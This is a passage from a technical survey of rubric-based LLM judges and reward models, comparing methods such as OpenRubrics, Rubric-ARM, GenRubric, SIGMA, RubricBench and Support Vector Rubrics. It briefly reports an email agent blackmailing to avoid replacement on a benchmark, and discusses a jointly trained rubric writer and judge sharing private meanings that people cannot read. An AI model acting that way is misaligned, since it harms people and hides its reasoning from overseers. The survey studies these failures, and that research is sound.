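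The case for criteria is strongest for open-ended requests. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* includes two judges built on Qwen3-8B, a version of JudgeLRM and the paper's own judge, which writes a rubric. On RewardBench's harder chat section, the rubric-writing judge scored 84.8% and the JudgeLRM version scored 60.5%. On reasoning, the rubric-writing judge scored lower, with 83.4% against 93.7%. RM-R1's two families show the same pattern, and the gap in chat is far too large to be chance. But the gap can't be attributed entirely to the rubric, because the rubric-writing judge was also trained directly on its criteria and findings, and the two judges probably learned from different data.

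A cleaner experiment would train four judges from one base model on the same pairs, one for each combination of rubric or no rubric and low or high length limit, and repeat each run several times. RM-R1's rubric ablation and length experiment use different base models. The tests should include human preferences or RMB, since differences seem hardest to detect on RewardBench.

Researchers could test whether judges write criteria unprompted by counting how often criteria appear in the judgments of RM-R1's version without a rubric, before and after training. If criteria become more common, outcome rewards teach judges to write them. Researchers could also train a version whose reward is reduced whenever it states a general standard. If that version judged just as well by comparing the responses directly, judges would not need to write criteria.

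A researcher could also leave the training alone, replace the rubric in a finished judgment with one written for an unrelated request, and let the judge continue from there. If the verdicts stayed as accurate, the rubric was not guiding them. Zhang and colleagues change the rubric while keeping the judge fixed, but their condition without a rubric also has no written reasoning, so the gap between it and the others combines the effects of the rubric and the reasoning.

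## Rubric writers trained separately from the judge

When one model, the writer, produces a rubric and another, the judge, applies it, the rubric is easy to replace without changing the judge, which is awkward when a single model writes both the criteria and the judgment in one output. People can also correct the rubric before judging starts, developers can store and reuse it, and researchers can compare two rubrics by giving them to the same judge.

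Researchers can also compare judges on the same rubric. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave six-item rubrics to Qwen3 models of four sizes and checked their answers on each item against GPT-4o's. The 8B model's written answers had a weighted accuracy of 88.8%, and the 0.6B model's had 37.0%. A simple classifier applied to the 0.6B model's internal activations reached 80.2%, so part of that model's problem was stating its answer. A judge can therefore give a wrong verdict even with a good rubric, which adds noise when developers use its verdicts to train the rubric writer.

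### OpenRubrics: general rules from labelled pairs

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, turned existing preference pairs into training data for rubric writers. GPT-4.1-mini reads the instruction and both responses, with a label showing which one won, and works in three steps:

1. It lists the explicit requirements in the instruction as hard rules.
2. It notes what made the preferred response better.
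3. It rewrites each of these observations as a general principle that mentions no names, facts or events.

Liu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen3-8B model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, and called the result Rubric-RM. To filter the rubrics in their dataset, they had Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite use each one to judge the pair it was written for. A rubric written for a single pair stayed in the dataset only if the verdict matched the label.

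GPT-4.1-mini sees both responses, but the trained writer sees only the instruction, so its rubrics are blind to the responses. The third step makes this possible, because a writer can predict from the instruction that a good response should support its claims, but not that one response will cite a particular report. The same step also removes useful facts. A principle can require accuracy without giving the right answer, so these rubrics lack the reference solutions that may have helped EvalPlanner with mathematics.

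In one example, a user asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric writer lists the length limit as a hard rule, along with principles such as original expression and a consistent tone. JudgeLRM and another reasoning judge chose the longer response, which broke the limit. Rubric-RM checked the limit first and chose the shorter one. Its judge was trained on evaluations that begin with a "gatekeeper", the most important criterion that can be checked without relying on opinion.

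Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% over ten sets of test results, while an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics averaged 57.7%. Training changed both the writer and the judge, so the 12.4-point gain does not isolate the value of better rubrics. A comparison using two commercial models comes closer to isolating it. Gemini averaged 64.9% when it judged directly and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini. Almost half of that gain came from one test of precise instruction following, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On the ordinary chat part of RewardBench, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. Rubrics seem to help most when a response must meet exact requirements, and they can lower accuracy when the better response is already easy to recognize.

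### CDRRM: a short rubric for each pair

Most rubrics in the OpenRubrics data have at least seven items, and many of those items may be unnecessary. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed up to three items per rubric from the training data and retrained the judge. Validation accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%, although a score that high leaves little room for any item to matter.

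Liu, Yan and colleagues designed their own method to produce fewer, more decisive rubric items. Qwen3-235B first analyses each response on the dimensions relevant to the task, such as logic or safety, and must quote the text that supports each finding. It then compares the analyses of the preferred and rejected responses and writes a short rubric that explains the difference. As in OpenRubrics, they keep a rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred response. They trained an 8B rubric writer on 3,000 such examples. Unlike the OpenRubrics writer, this one reads both responses when it writes a rubric, so every pair needs a new one.

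They compared CDRRM with two variants built on the same 8B model:

| Rubric | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| From a writer trained on rubrics made in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| From the CDRRM writer | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The judge in the last row was untrained, and fine-tuning it raised the average by only 1.2 points more. If the other judges were also untrained, as seems likely, the differences between the rows come entirely from the rubrics, and this comparison isolates the rubric's effect much better than the OpenRubrics one does. Analysing the responses first helps most on RM-Bench, where the wrong response may have the more attractive style.

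But like other informed criteria, these rubrics may be post-hoc rationalizations. The CDRRM writer learned from rubrics designed to explain why one response had won, so it may have learned to spot the winner and write rules that favour it. In a published example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One response is a single complete sentence, and the other is a long report that breaks off partway through. Two rules in the rubric count against the report. One reasonably forbids answers that are cut off mid-sentence. The other forbids headings and bullet points that the user didn't request, although many executive summaries have them.

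Researchers could test whether a rubric's rules are aimed at one particular response by applying the rubric to new responses to the same instruction. Such rules would often fail to separate good responses from bad ones, which a good standard should still do.

### Rubric-ARM: training the writer and the judge in turn

Fine-tuning teaches a writer to imitate rubrics that worked for other models. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted the writer to produce rubrics that work for its own judge. Most of them had also worked on OpenRubrics. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with a writer and a judge fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B in much the same way, then improves both with GRPO.

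Let x be the instruction, a and b the responses, and o* the label. The writer π_r samples a rubric r, and the judge π_j uses it to reach a verdict o. Averaged over the preference pairs, training maximizes the probability of a correct verdict:

$$\max_{\theta_r,\theta_j}\; \mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_r(\cdot\mid x;\,\theta_r)}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_j(\cdot\mid x,a,b,r;\,\theta_j)}\big[\mathbf{1}(o=o^*)\big]$$

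θ_r and θ_j are the parameters of the rubric writer and the judge, and the bracket is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The formula is EvalPlanner's sum over plans with a rubric in place of the plan, but Rubric-ARM's writer works without seeing the responses in use as well as in training.

If both models changed at once, each would be adapting to a moving target. Xu and colleagues therefore update them in turn:

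1. **The judge's turn.** The frozen writer produces one rubric for each instruction, which stays the same throughout this phase. The judge writes seven judgments of the pair. Each earns a reward for a correct verdict and another for its format, which must include an explanation for every rubric item, an overall justification and a decision.
2. **The writer's turn.** The writer produces six rubrics for the same instruction. The frozen judge applies each one once, always choosing the most probable next token. A rubric earns 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

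The cycle runs three times, each time on a new part of the data.

In one published test case, a user describes the suffering that wars cause, then asks whether a thumb war is violent, either physically or psychologically. Response A discusses armed conflict. Response B, the preferred one, calls a thumb war a harmless pastime. If this pair were in the training data, the writer might produce six rubrics. Four might require an answer about thumb wars and lead the judge to B, while the other two ask for depth on the suffering that war causes and lead it to A. GRPO would then give each of the first four rubrics a credit of about +0.71 and each of the other two about −1.41. As in SPCT, training compares different criteria for one instruction, but here the credit goes only to the text of the criteria, not to the judgment.

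The finished writer's rubric for this case has two hard rules: the response must address whether a thumb war is violence, and it must consider both physical and psychological aspects. It then lists principles such as clear definitions and a respectful tone. The judge finds that A does not mention thumb wars and chooses B, whereas JudgeLRM chose A.

Xu and colleagues justify training the judge first with an analysis of the noise in the updates. Let p(r) be the probability that the judge is right when it uses rubric r, and let u(r) be the gradient of the rubric's log-probability, the direction that makes r more likely. The variance of the writer's update is then

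$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\lVert u(r)\rVert^2\big]+\operatorname{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u(r)\big)$$

The first term comes from randomness in the verdict, and the second from differences between rubrics. The second term disappears during the judge's turn because the rubric is fixed. Xu and colleagues conclude from this, and from an assumption about the relative size of the gradients, that early updates to the writer are noisier than those to the judge.

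The analysis fits the actual training only loosely. During the writer's turn, the frozen judge always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same verdict whenever it applies the same rubric to the same pair. This makes p(r) either 0 or 1, and the first term vanishes. The proof also compares two kinds of update, not two training orders.

The experiments give more direct evidence, but it isn't strong. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the same ten tests as Rubric-RM. The average fell to 72.4% when the writer was trained first and to 72.6% without the format reward. Most of each drop came from the test of precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4% and 25.6%, respectively. Over the other nine tests, the average losses were 0.8 and 0.6 points. Scores on the instruction-following test are also unstable, since the untrained Qwen3-8B baseline scores 8.1% on it in *OpenRubrics*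 and 21.9% in the Rubric-ARM experiments.

Rubric-ARM's 4.7-point lead over Rubric-RM is more convincing, because Rubric-ARM scored higher on all ten tests. It also led by 63.2% to 60.3% on a benchmark of creative writing preferences, a domain on which neither judge had trained. However, reinforcement learning changed both the writer and the judge, and neither ablation separates the effects of the two changes. Pairing the new judge with the old writer would show how much of the lead comes from the rubrics.

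Xu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM to provide the rewards for training a 7B chat model with GRPO. The judge used the same rubric for all the responses to a prompt. It compared each response with a reference response twice, once in each order, and the reward was the fraction of those comparisons that the response won. The chat model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.2% to 44.8%, compared with 42.7% when the rewards came from RM-R1.

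Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, adapted the alternating method to a pointwise judge. Pointwise rubrics often produce ties, since two responses that each pass five of six items get the same score if the items count equally. Their method scores with probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If the judge gives a 90% probability that one response meets an item and a 60% probability that the other does, the scores can differ even though both answers would be "yes". The reinforcement learning still needs only preference pairs. They report competitive accuracy and consistent gains in models trained with the method's rewards.

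### GenRubric: learning from agreement between rubrics

A rubric writer trained on preference pairs learns which criteria separate the responses in those pairs, so it may never learn about a requirement that both responses met or both missed. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a writer on instructions alone, after fine-tuning it on about 207,000 synthetic rubric examples.

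The writer produces eight rubrics for an instruction. A fixed model writes one response to satisfy each rubric, and then scores every response with every rubric. If s_ij is the score of response i under rubric j, P_j is the highest score possible under that rubric and m is the number of valid rubrics, the main reward for rubric i is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

Suppose three rubrics for a question about a medicine have equally weighted items. Rubric A covers the dose and side effects, B covers side effects and when to see a doctor, and C covers all three. A response that meets only A's items scores 1 under A, 1/2 under B and 2/3 under C, so A's reward is the average, 0.72. A response that meets C's items gets full marks under every rubric, so C's reward is 1. The method thus favours rubrics that cover what the others cover. Smaller rewards encourage items that separate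 the responses and penalize items whose answers always match.

Agreement with other rubrics is a limited measure of quality. If all the other rubrics omit a dangerous drug interaction, a rubric that includes it gets no higher score from them. The reward also favours long rubrics, because a response written to meet more requirements will usually satisfy more of the other rubrics.

To test the rubric writer, Chen and colleagues took 700 questions in medicine, finance, law and research, each with a rubric written by experts. Eight models answered every question. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the answers twice, once with the generated rubric and once with the experts' rubric. Chen and colleagues then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The answers and the judge were the same both times, so only the rubric could change the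 ranking.

The correlation for GenRubric's 8B writer rose from 0.324 after fine-tuning to 0.452 after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the main reward, for agreement between rubrics, which alone raised the correlation to 0.438. The writer slightly outperformed GPT-5.2, which was only prompted to write rubrics and scored 0.434. However, the writer had trained on other questions from the medical, financial and legal datasets used in the test, though without their rubrics. In professional fields absent from its training, its correlation was 0.210, compared with 0.122 for its base model and 0.193 for GPT-5.2.

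Length may explain some of the 8B writer's success. Its rubrics average 1,253 tokens, about five times as long as those of an ordinary Qwen3-8B. But GPT-5.2's rubrics did nearly as well at half that length, so length is not the whole explanation.

*Generating and Refining Dynamic Evaluation Rubrics for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wang and Blanco, 2026) avoids labelled responses in a different way. According to Chen and colleagues, a strong model acts as a meta-judge that judges rubrics instead of responses, and its preferences between rubrics are used to refine the rubric writer. The writer gets direct feedback on the text of its rubrics, but it can learn only the meta-judge's idea of a good rubric.

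### Rubrics that only one judge understands

Joint training rewards the writer and judge for reaching the right verdict, regardless of what the rubric would mean to anyone else. Suppose the writer's rubrics often require "a balanced answer" to requests for advice, and shorter answers usually win in the training pairs. The judge could learn to treat "balanced" as "short". This would improve the verdicts and earn both models more reward, but a person reading the rubric would misunderstand the standard, and another judge would apply it differently.

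Rubric-ARM has some protection against this. Its rubric writer does not receive the responses, so it cannot use a code to tell the judge which one is better. The format reward also makes the judge explain its finding on every rubric item, though it does not check whether the explanation uses words in their ordinary sense.

Chen and colleagues' test gives some evidence on how such rubrics work with an outside judge. The last column below shows how often a generated rubric agreed with the experts' rubric on which of two answers was better, or that they tied.

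| Rubric writer | Rank correlation | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.206 | 40.0% |
| Rubric-RM (8B) | 0.261 | 35.3% |
| Rubric-ARM | 0.244 | 31.3% |
| Rubric-ARROW | 0.221 | 26.9% |
| GenRubric (8B) | 0.452 | 60.9% |

Rubric-ARM beat Rubric-RM on all ten tests with its own judge, but its rubrics did slightly worse than Rubric-RM's with the outside judge. Joint training may have fitted the rubric writer to its own judge, but ties are at least as likely an explanation. Rubric-ARM's rubrics average only 144 tokens, and strong answers will often tie by passing every item when the items are few and general. A tie counts as an error whenever the experts' rubric ranks one answer higher. Rubric-ARM's own judge avoids ties by comparing two responses directly, and Rubric-ARROW's uses probabilities, but the outside judge gave only yes-or-no answers. The questions also required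 more expert knowledge than general chat, which may have contributed.

A fairer test would give Rubric-ARM's rubrics to Rubric-RM's judge, and vice versa, on the same response pairs. If each rubric writer did clearly better with its own judge, the likely cause would be private meanings shared by that writer and judge.

GenRubric keeps its judge fixed during training, so the two models cannot adapt to each other, but the writer could still adapt to that particular judge. To test how far the results depend on the judge, Chen and colleagues repeated their evaluation with GLM-5.2 in place of Qwen3.5-27B. The 8B writer's correlation fell only from 0.452 to 0.437, while its base model's rose from 0.170 to 0.185. The 4B and 14B writers also kept large leads over their base models. This is good evidence that GenRubric's rubrics work with more than one capable judge. The repeated evaluation did not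 include Rubric-ARM or Rubric-ARROW, where dependence on the judge is a greater concern.

### A model that writes its own rubrics and grades itself

DeepSeek's description of V3.2 does not specify who wrote the rubrics. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a research project from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, documents a complete system in which the same model writes and applies them. Qwen 3.6-27B wrote the training tasks and rubrics, checked them, and graded responses to the tasks. The model being trained started from the same Qwen model. The main outside guidance was a written specification of good behaviour, adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

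The tasks come in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether an agent has permission to act. For each task, the model writes a prompt, a rubric, and examples of successful and failed responses. It checks that the successful example passes every item, that the failed ones fail the intended items, and that the rubric agrees with the specification. It also attempts both tasks and rejects the pair as too easy if neither attempt fails an item.

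During reinforcement learning, the reward is the share of rubric items that a response passes, multiplied by the share of the specification's eight sections that it satisfies. A response that passes three of four items and satisfies six of the eight sections gets 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. A response that scores zero on either measure gets no reward, however well it does on the other.

The model's own scores alone would be circular evidence of progress, so Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues tested it on existing safety benchmarks, which put it in situations unlike its training tasks. On Agentic Misalignment, where an email agent learns that it will be replaced, the rate of harmful actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 9.0%. On AgentHarm, which tests compliance with harmful requests to use tools, the harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.9.

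Training with the specification score alone raised the AgentHarm score to 26.7, worse than before training. Training with the rubric score alone lowered it to 16.1 but did little for Agentic Misalignment. The rubrics therefore added something that the general specification did not, even though the same model wrote and applied them. Reinforcement learning was not essential, since fine-tuning on responses selected with the same two scores reduced AgentHarm to 14.8 and Agentic Misalignment to 3.8%.

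## How model-written criteria compare with human-written ones

SIGMA showed that a model's own rubrics can be good enough to train on, but it did not show how they compare with human-written rubrics for the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues released RubricBench in March 2026 to make that comparison.

### Pairs chosen to mislead

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of responses from three existing datasets: HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. General chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, coding and STEM about 24% each, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%. Zhang and colleagues considered most pairs in the original datasets too easy, and kept a pair only if it met at least one of these conditions:

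- The instruction has several requirements, some of them unstated. A user who wants to explain blockchain to their grandparents needs an answer without jargon, even if the request doesn't mention it.
- The rejected response looks better on the surface, because it is much longer, has better formatting, or sounds more confident or professional.
- The pair is hard to reason about. Several judge models evaluated each candidate pair, and their reasoning had to contain at least two different kinds of error, such as an invented step or a forgotten requirement.

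Nine experts wrote the rubrics blind. Two of them worked separately on each instruction, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only the items they agreed on. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six items. They include unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

Each judge then evaluated the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction alone, and with the human rubric. The model, prompts and sampling settings stayed the same. The paper says that judges without a rubric gave a verdict with no written reasoning, but the prompt in its appendix includes an instruction to compare the responses and explain the reasoning first. If the judges followed that prompt, the experiment compares rubrics with reasoning without a rubric.

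### Accuracy with each kind of rubric

The last two columns show the differences between the scores:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own rubric | Further gain from human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 19.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 6.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 3.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 4.4 | 28.3 |
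| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 1.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 2.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 3.1 | 22.1 |

Every judge did better with its own rubric than with none, but the five that already scored above 50% gained only about two to four points. Human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points and removed most of the differences between judges. With them, six of the seven judges scored between 82.5% and 85.3%, and DeepSeek-v3.2, the weakest without a rubric, came second.

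Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models can apply good criteria but cannot reliably write them, and report that sampling more rubrics or revising them did not close the gap. In a small study that supports this conclusion, two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs, so using its rubrics instead of the human ones lowered accuracy about as much for people as for the model. However, the annotators never judged without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Gemini's rubrics misled them or just gave them too little help.

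### What the models' rubrics lack

Zhang and colleagues compared the rubrics themselves by having a Qwen3 model match items in the generated rubrics to items in the human ones. Two items match only if they check the same constraint and would accept and reject essentially the same responses. For example, if three items in a twelve-item generated rubric match two items in a five-item human rubric, the generated rubric has recovered 40% of the human items, and 75% of its own items are unmatched.

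The table covers five methods that prompt a model to write a rubric, including a prompted version of OpenRubrics:

| Method | Items per rubric | Human items recovered | Generated items unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

Even CheckEval, which starts from general criteria chosen by people, misses nearly half of the items in human-written rubrics. A typical human rubric has five items, so CheckEval misses two or three of them, although its own rubrics are about three times as long.

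The requirements missing from model-written rubrics are often about whether to do the task at all. One user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB and wants it "to handle all the cases". The experts' rubric requires the response to say that this is unrealistic and to say which queries it supports. The model's rubric requires particular libraries and a design pattern, none of which the user mentioned. The judge therefore prefers code that falsely claims to cover every case over a partial solution that is honest about its limits.

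The same problem occurs with safety requests, where judges using their own rubrics got 25% to 39% of the pairs right, compared with 89% to 95% with human rubrics. In one case, a user asks for fetishistic content about a real celebrity. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the model's rubric requires the physical details in the request, so a refusal fails it.

### A savings question with no interest rate

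Another user writes, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". Response A asks for the interest rate, while Response B assumes 3% and calculates a figure.

The experts' three items for this instruction require a response to notice that important information is missing, avoid a specific calculation based on guesses, and ask for the missing details. Response A passes all three. The model's rubric instead checks whether the calculation is correct under whatever assumptions the response makes, so Response B passes and Response A fails because it contains no calculation.

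The calculation can be correct but useless to the user. A single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3%, but to about 519,000 at 5%. If the user meant to save 120,000 every year, the total at 3% would be about 5.7 million. A judge using the model's rubric would accept any of these figures if the arithmetic was right, and the rubric has no criterion for checking where the rate came from.

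The human rubric is debatable too. Many people would welcome an answer that gave an example at 3%, clearly labelled it as an example, and then asked for the real rate, but the experts' second item appears to rule that out. Still, that item reflects a judgment about what the user needs. The model's rubric includes no such judgment because it is written as if the request were a complete arithmetic problem.

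### Testing the explanation

DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% without a rubric, which is below chance, largely because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for rejected responses with attractive surface features and for pairs that had already confused judge models. RM-R1's 32B version scored 91.4% on RewardBench but 44.6% on these pairs. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a judge errs on ordinary requests, where the gain from a rubric may also be much smaller.

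Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, repeated parts of the experiment. As in the original, judging was more accurate with human rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with them and 59.0% with its own. But GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, almost 16 points more than in the original, although the two prompts are nearly the same. Sun and colleagues also found no general benefit from self-written rubrics. Across five judges, average accuracy was 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with a self-written one. Self-written rubrics helped two judges and hurt the other three, including GPT-4o-mini, which lost 4.3 points.

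The wording of the prompt used to request a rubric also matters. With Sun and colleagues' prompt, Gemini-3-Flash got 50.0% of the safety pairs right using its own rubrics, about twice its score in the original experiment. That is still far below the score with human rubrics, but it suggests that the prompts caused some of the safety failures. The new prompt also told the model not to put a guessed answer in its rubric. This may have kept wrong answers out, but it also ruled out the reference solutions that seem to help judges with mathematics.

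The share of unmatched items is a poor measure of how many items are wrong. Zhang and colleagues call it the "hallucination rate", but an item can be sensible without appearing in a list of four to six essentials. They had Claude 4.5 Haiku rate how necessary each item was on a scale of 1 to 5, where 1 means irrelevant or invented. Only 17.9% of the model-written items and 10.1% of the human-written ones got a 1. If these items are typical, most unmatched items have at least some connection to the request.

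Such items can still lower a judge's score by outweighing better ones. OpenRubrics recovers almost half of the human items, which is more than two items from a typical rubric, yet Gemini-3-Flash scored only 58.1% with it. The same judge reached 75.4% with two items picked at random from the human rubric. The generated rubrics contain on average about eleven items that match no human item, and these probably dilute the useful ones. Recovering more human items did not reliably help either. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, CheckEval recovered more of them than OpenRubrics but scored four points lower. Longer rubrics are therefore unlikely to close the gap unless the judge can also identify which items should decide the verdict.

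The experiment also covers only some of the judges that write their own criteria. All the models in the main comparison wrote their rubrics blind, while EvalPlanner's trained judge, DeepSeek-GRM and OpenRS write informed criteria. The models were also prompted, not trained, to write rubrics. The available evidence on trained models isn't encouraging. RM-R1 did worse than chance, and Rubric-ARM scored 48.6% when Sun and colleagues tested it. GPT-OSS-120B scored 52.0% with Rubric-ARM's rubrics and 55.2% without any rubric. Rubric-ARM's writer has only 8 billion parameters, so these results don't rule out a benefit from training a larger one.

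### Support Vector Rubrics: a bank of learned criteria

Sun and colleagues think that self-written rubrics fail because they list general qualities, such as clarity and completeness, that two decent responses will both satisfy. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), uses preference pairs to learn items that separate responses close in quality, and stores about 1,000 of these items in a bank. Given a new instruction, it selects six items without reading the responses.

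For each item i, the judge decides whether responses a and b pass, and which does better. These findings become a number z_i between −1.25 and 1.25: a difference in pass or fail counts for 1 and the preference for 0.25. The total is

$$F(x,a,b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,a,b)$$

Here w_i is the item's general importance, and α_i(x) is its relevance to the instruction x, which a small neural network estimates from the words in the instruction. Response a wins if F is positive. Suppose an item about keeping to the requested content has a combined weight α_i w_i of 0.6, and an item about a friendly tone has 0.2. If only a passes the first item and both pass the second, but b is friendlier, then F is 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70.

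Training takes three rounds on 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3. In each round, the system fits the weights and finds pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. These are the "support pairs" in the method's name, after the borderline examples that define a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. For each support pair, a language model writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. The system then adds items that separate the responses in these difficult cases and removes redundant or rarely useful ones.

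With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% on RubricBench, 0.3 points below the human-written rubrics. With four other judges and no retraining, the bank scored from 77.4% to 82.4%.

SVR scores about as well as the human rubrics, but other results suggest that it has not learned to write what the experts write. The two disagree about which response is better on 26.8% of the pairs. Two methods with these accuracies would disagree on about 28% if their errors were unrelated, so SVR and the human rubrics are getting different pairs right. In one example, a user asks for help polishing a personal statement for graduate school. The human rubric requires a revised text, but SVR prefers a neat list of suggestions because the bank has no item for whether the response did the task.

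A more complete set of criteria doesn't explain the score either. A single item from the bank gives 81.5%, so the other five add little. When Sun and colleagues kept all six items but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. They suggest that one criterion often settles a hard pair. But the selector may also have learned which kinds of response people preferred in HelpSteer3, one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose wording overlapped with the benchmarks, but that does not remove the annotators' general habits, such as preferring shorter answers.

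The choice of items is also hard to reconcile with the idea that SVR finds the requirement that matters most in each instruction. Nearly half of RubricBench consists of coding and STEM pairs, but items specific to those subjects account for only 34 of roughly 45,700 recorded selections. This is not necessarily a mistake, since a broad item such as accuracy can apply to code.

SVR brought almost no benefit elsewhere. Across the categories of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 87.2% with SVR. On safety, SVR lowered the judge's score from 91.4% to 82.8% on RewardBench and from 83.3% to 72.4% on RewardBench 2. The judge's own rubrics lowered the overall average to 78.5%. Sun and colleagues explain that judges already do well on these tests without criteria, but self-written rubrics can still clearly hurt a strong judge on easier material.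 Reporting SVR's RubricBench accuracy separately for pairs from HelpSteer3 and pairs from the other sources would help show whether SVR has learned general criteria or one dataset's preferences.

### Splitting broad items into narrower ones

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar diagnosis. In its method, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), the model writing the rubric reads eight sample answers to the instruction, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still doesn't see the responses to be judged, but the samples show how answers to the instruction tend to differ.

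RRD then improves its first rubric in several steps:

1. If more than two of the eight answers satisfy an item, a model splits it into narrower ones. "Explains the risks" might become one item about side effects and another about interactions with other drugs.
2. The system drops any item that favours an answer from Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better.
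3. It drops items that overlap with others, and stops after rejecting 15 proposals.
4. It sets the weights so that related items don't count several times over.

The reason for the last step comes from a bound on the probability of a wrong verdict. Let μ_k measure how strongly item k favours the better response on average, let Σ contain the variances and covariances of the items' errors, and let w be the weights. If the errors behave the same way whichever response is better, then

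$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right)$$

The bound on the error rate falls as the fraction inside the brackets grows. For three equally good items with independent errors of variance 1, equal weights make the fraction 9μ²/3 = 3μ². If two are duplicates, it falls to 9μ²/5 = 1.8μ², because the duplicates make the same mistakes. Halving the duplicates' weights raises it to 2μ², the same as for two independent items. The argument assumes that every item favours the better response on average. The numerical item in the savings example does the opposite, and no positive weight can fix that. RRD would drop it only if Llama3-8B invented a rate and GPT-4o did not.

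Shen and colleagues tested two judges on JudgeBench and on the human preferences in PPE. Each judge also wrote the rubrics it used:

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the instruction alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
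| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the instruction alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Some of that loss may be due to ties, but the result adds to the evidence that a prompted rubric can be worse than none. The full method beat judging without a rubric in every column.

The sample answers may explain much of the improvement on JudgeBench, where most questions have a correct answer. RRD reached 62.3% when GPT-4o wrote rubrics from its own samples alone, and 72.4% when it used only Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini is the stronger model, so its answers are more often correct, and a rubric based on them can include the right result. Shen and colleagues instead credit the variety of reasoning styles. On PPE's human preferences, where a correct answer is less often available, RRD still added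 6.6 points for GPT-4o, so the method doesn't depend entirely on solutions taken from the samples.

Shen and colleagues also used RRD's rubrics as rewards for training other models, and tested those models on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points on instruction following and 12.5 on completeness, but only 5.5 on factual accuracy. Training with generated rubrics therefore also improved scores on human-written ones.

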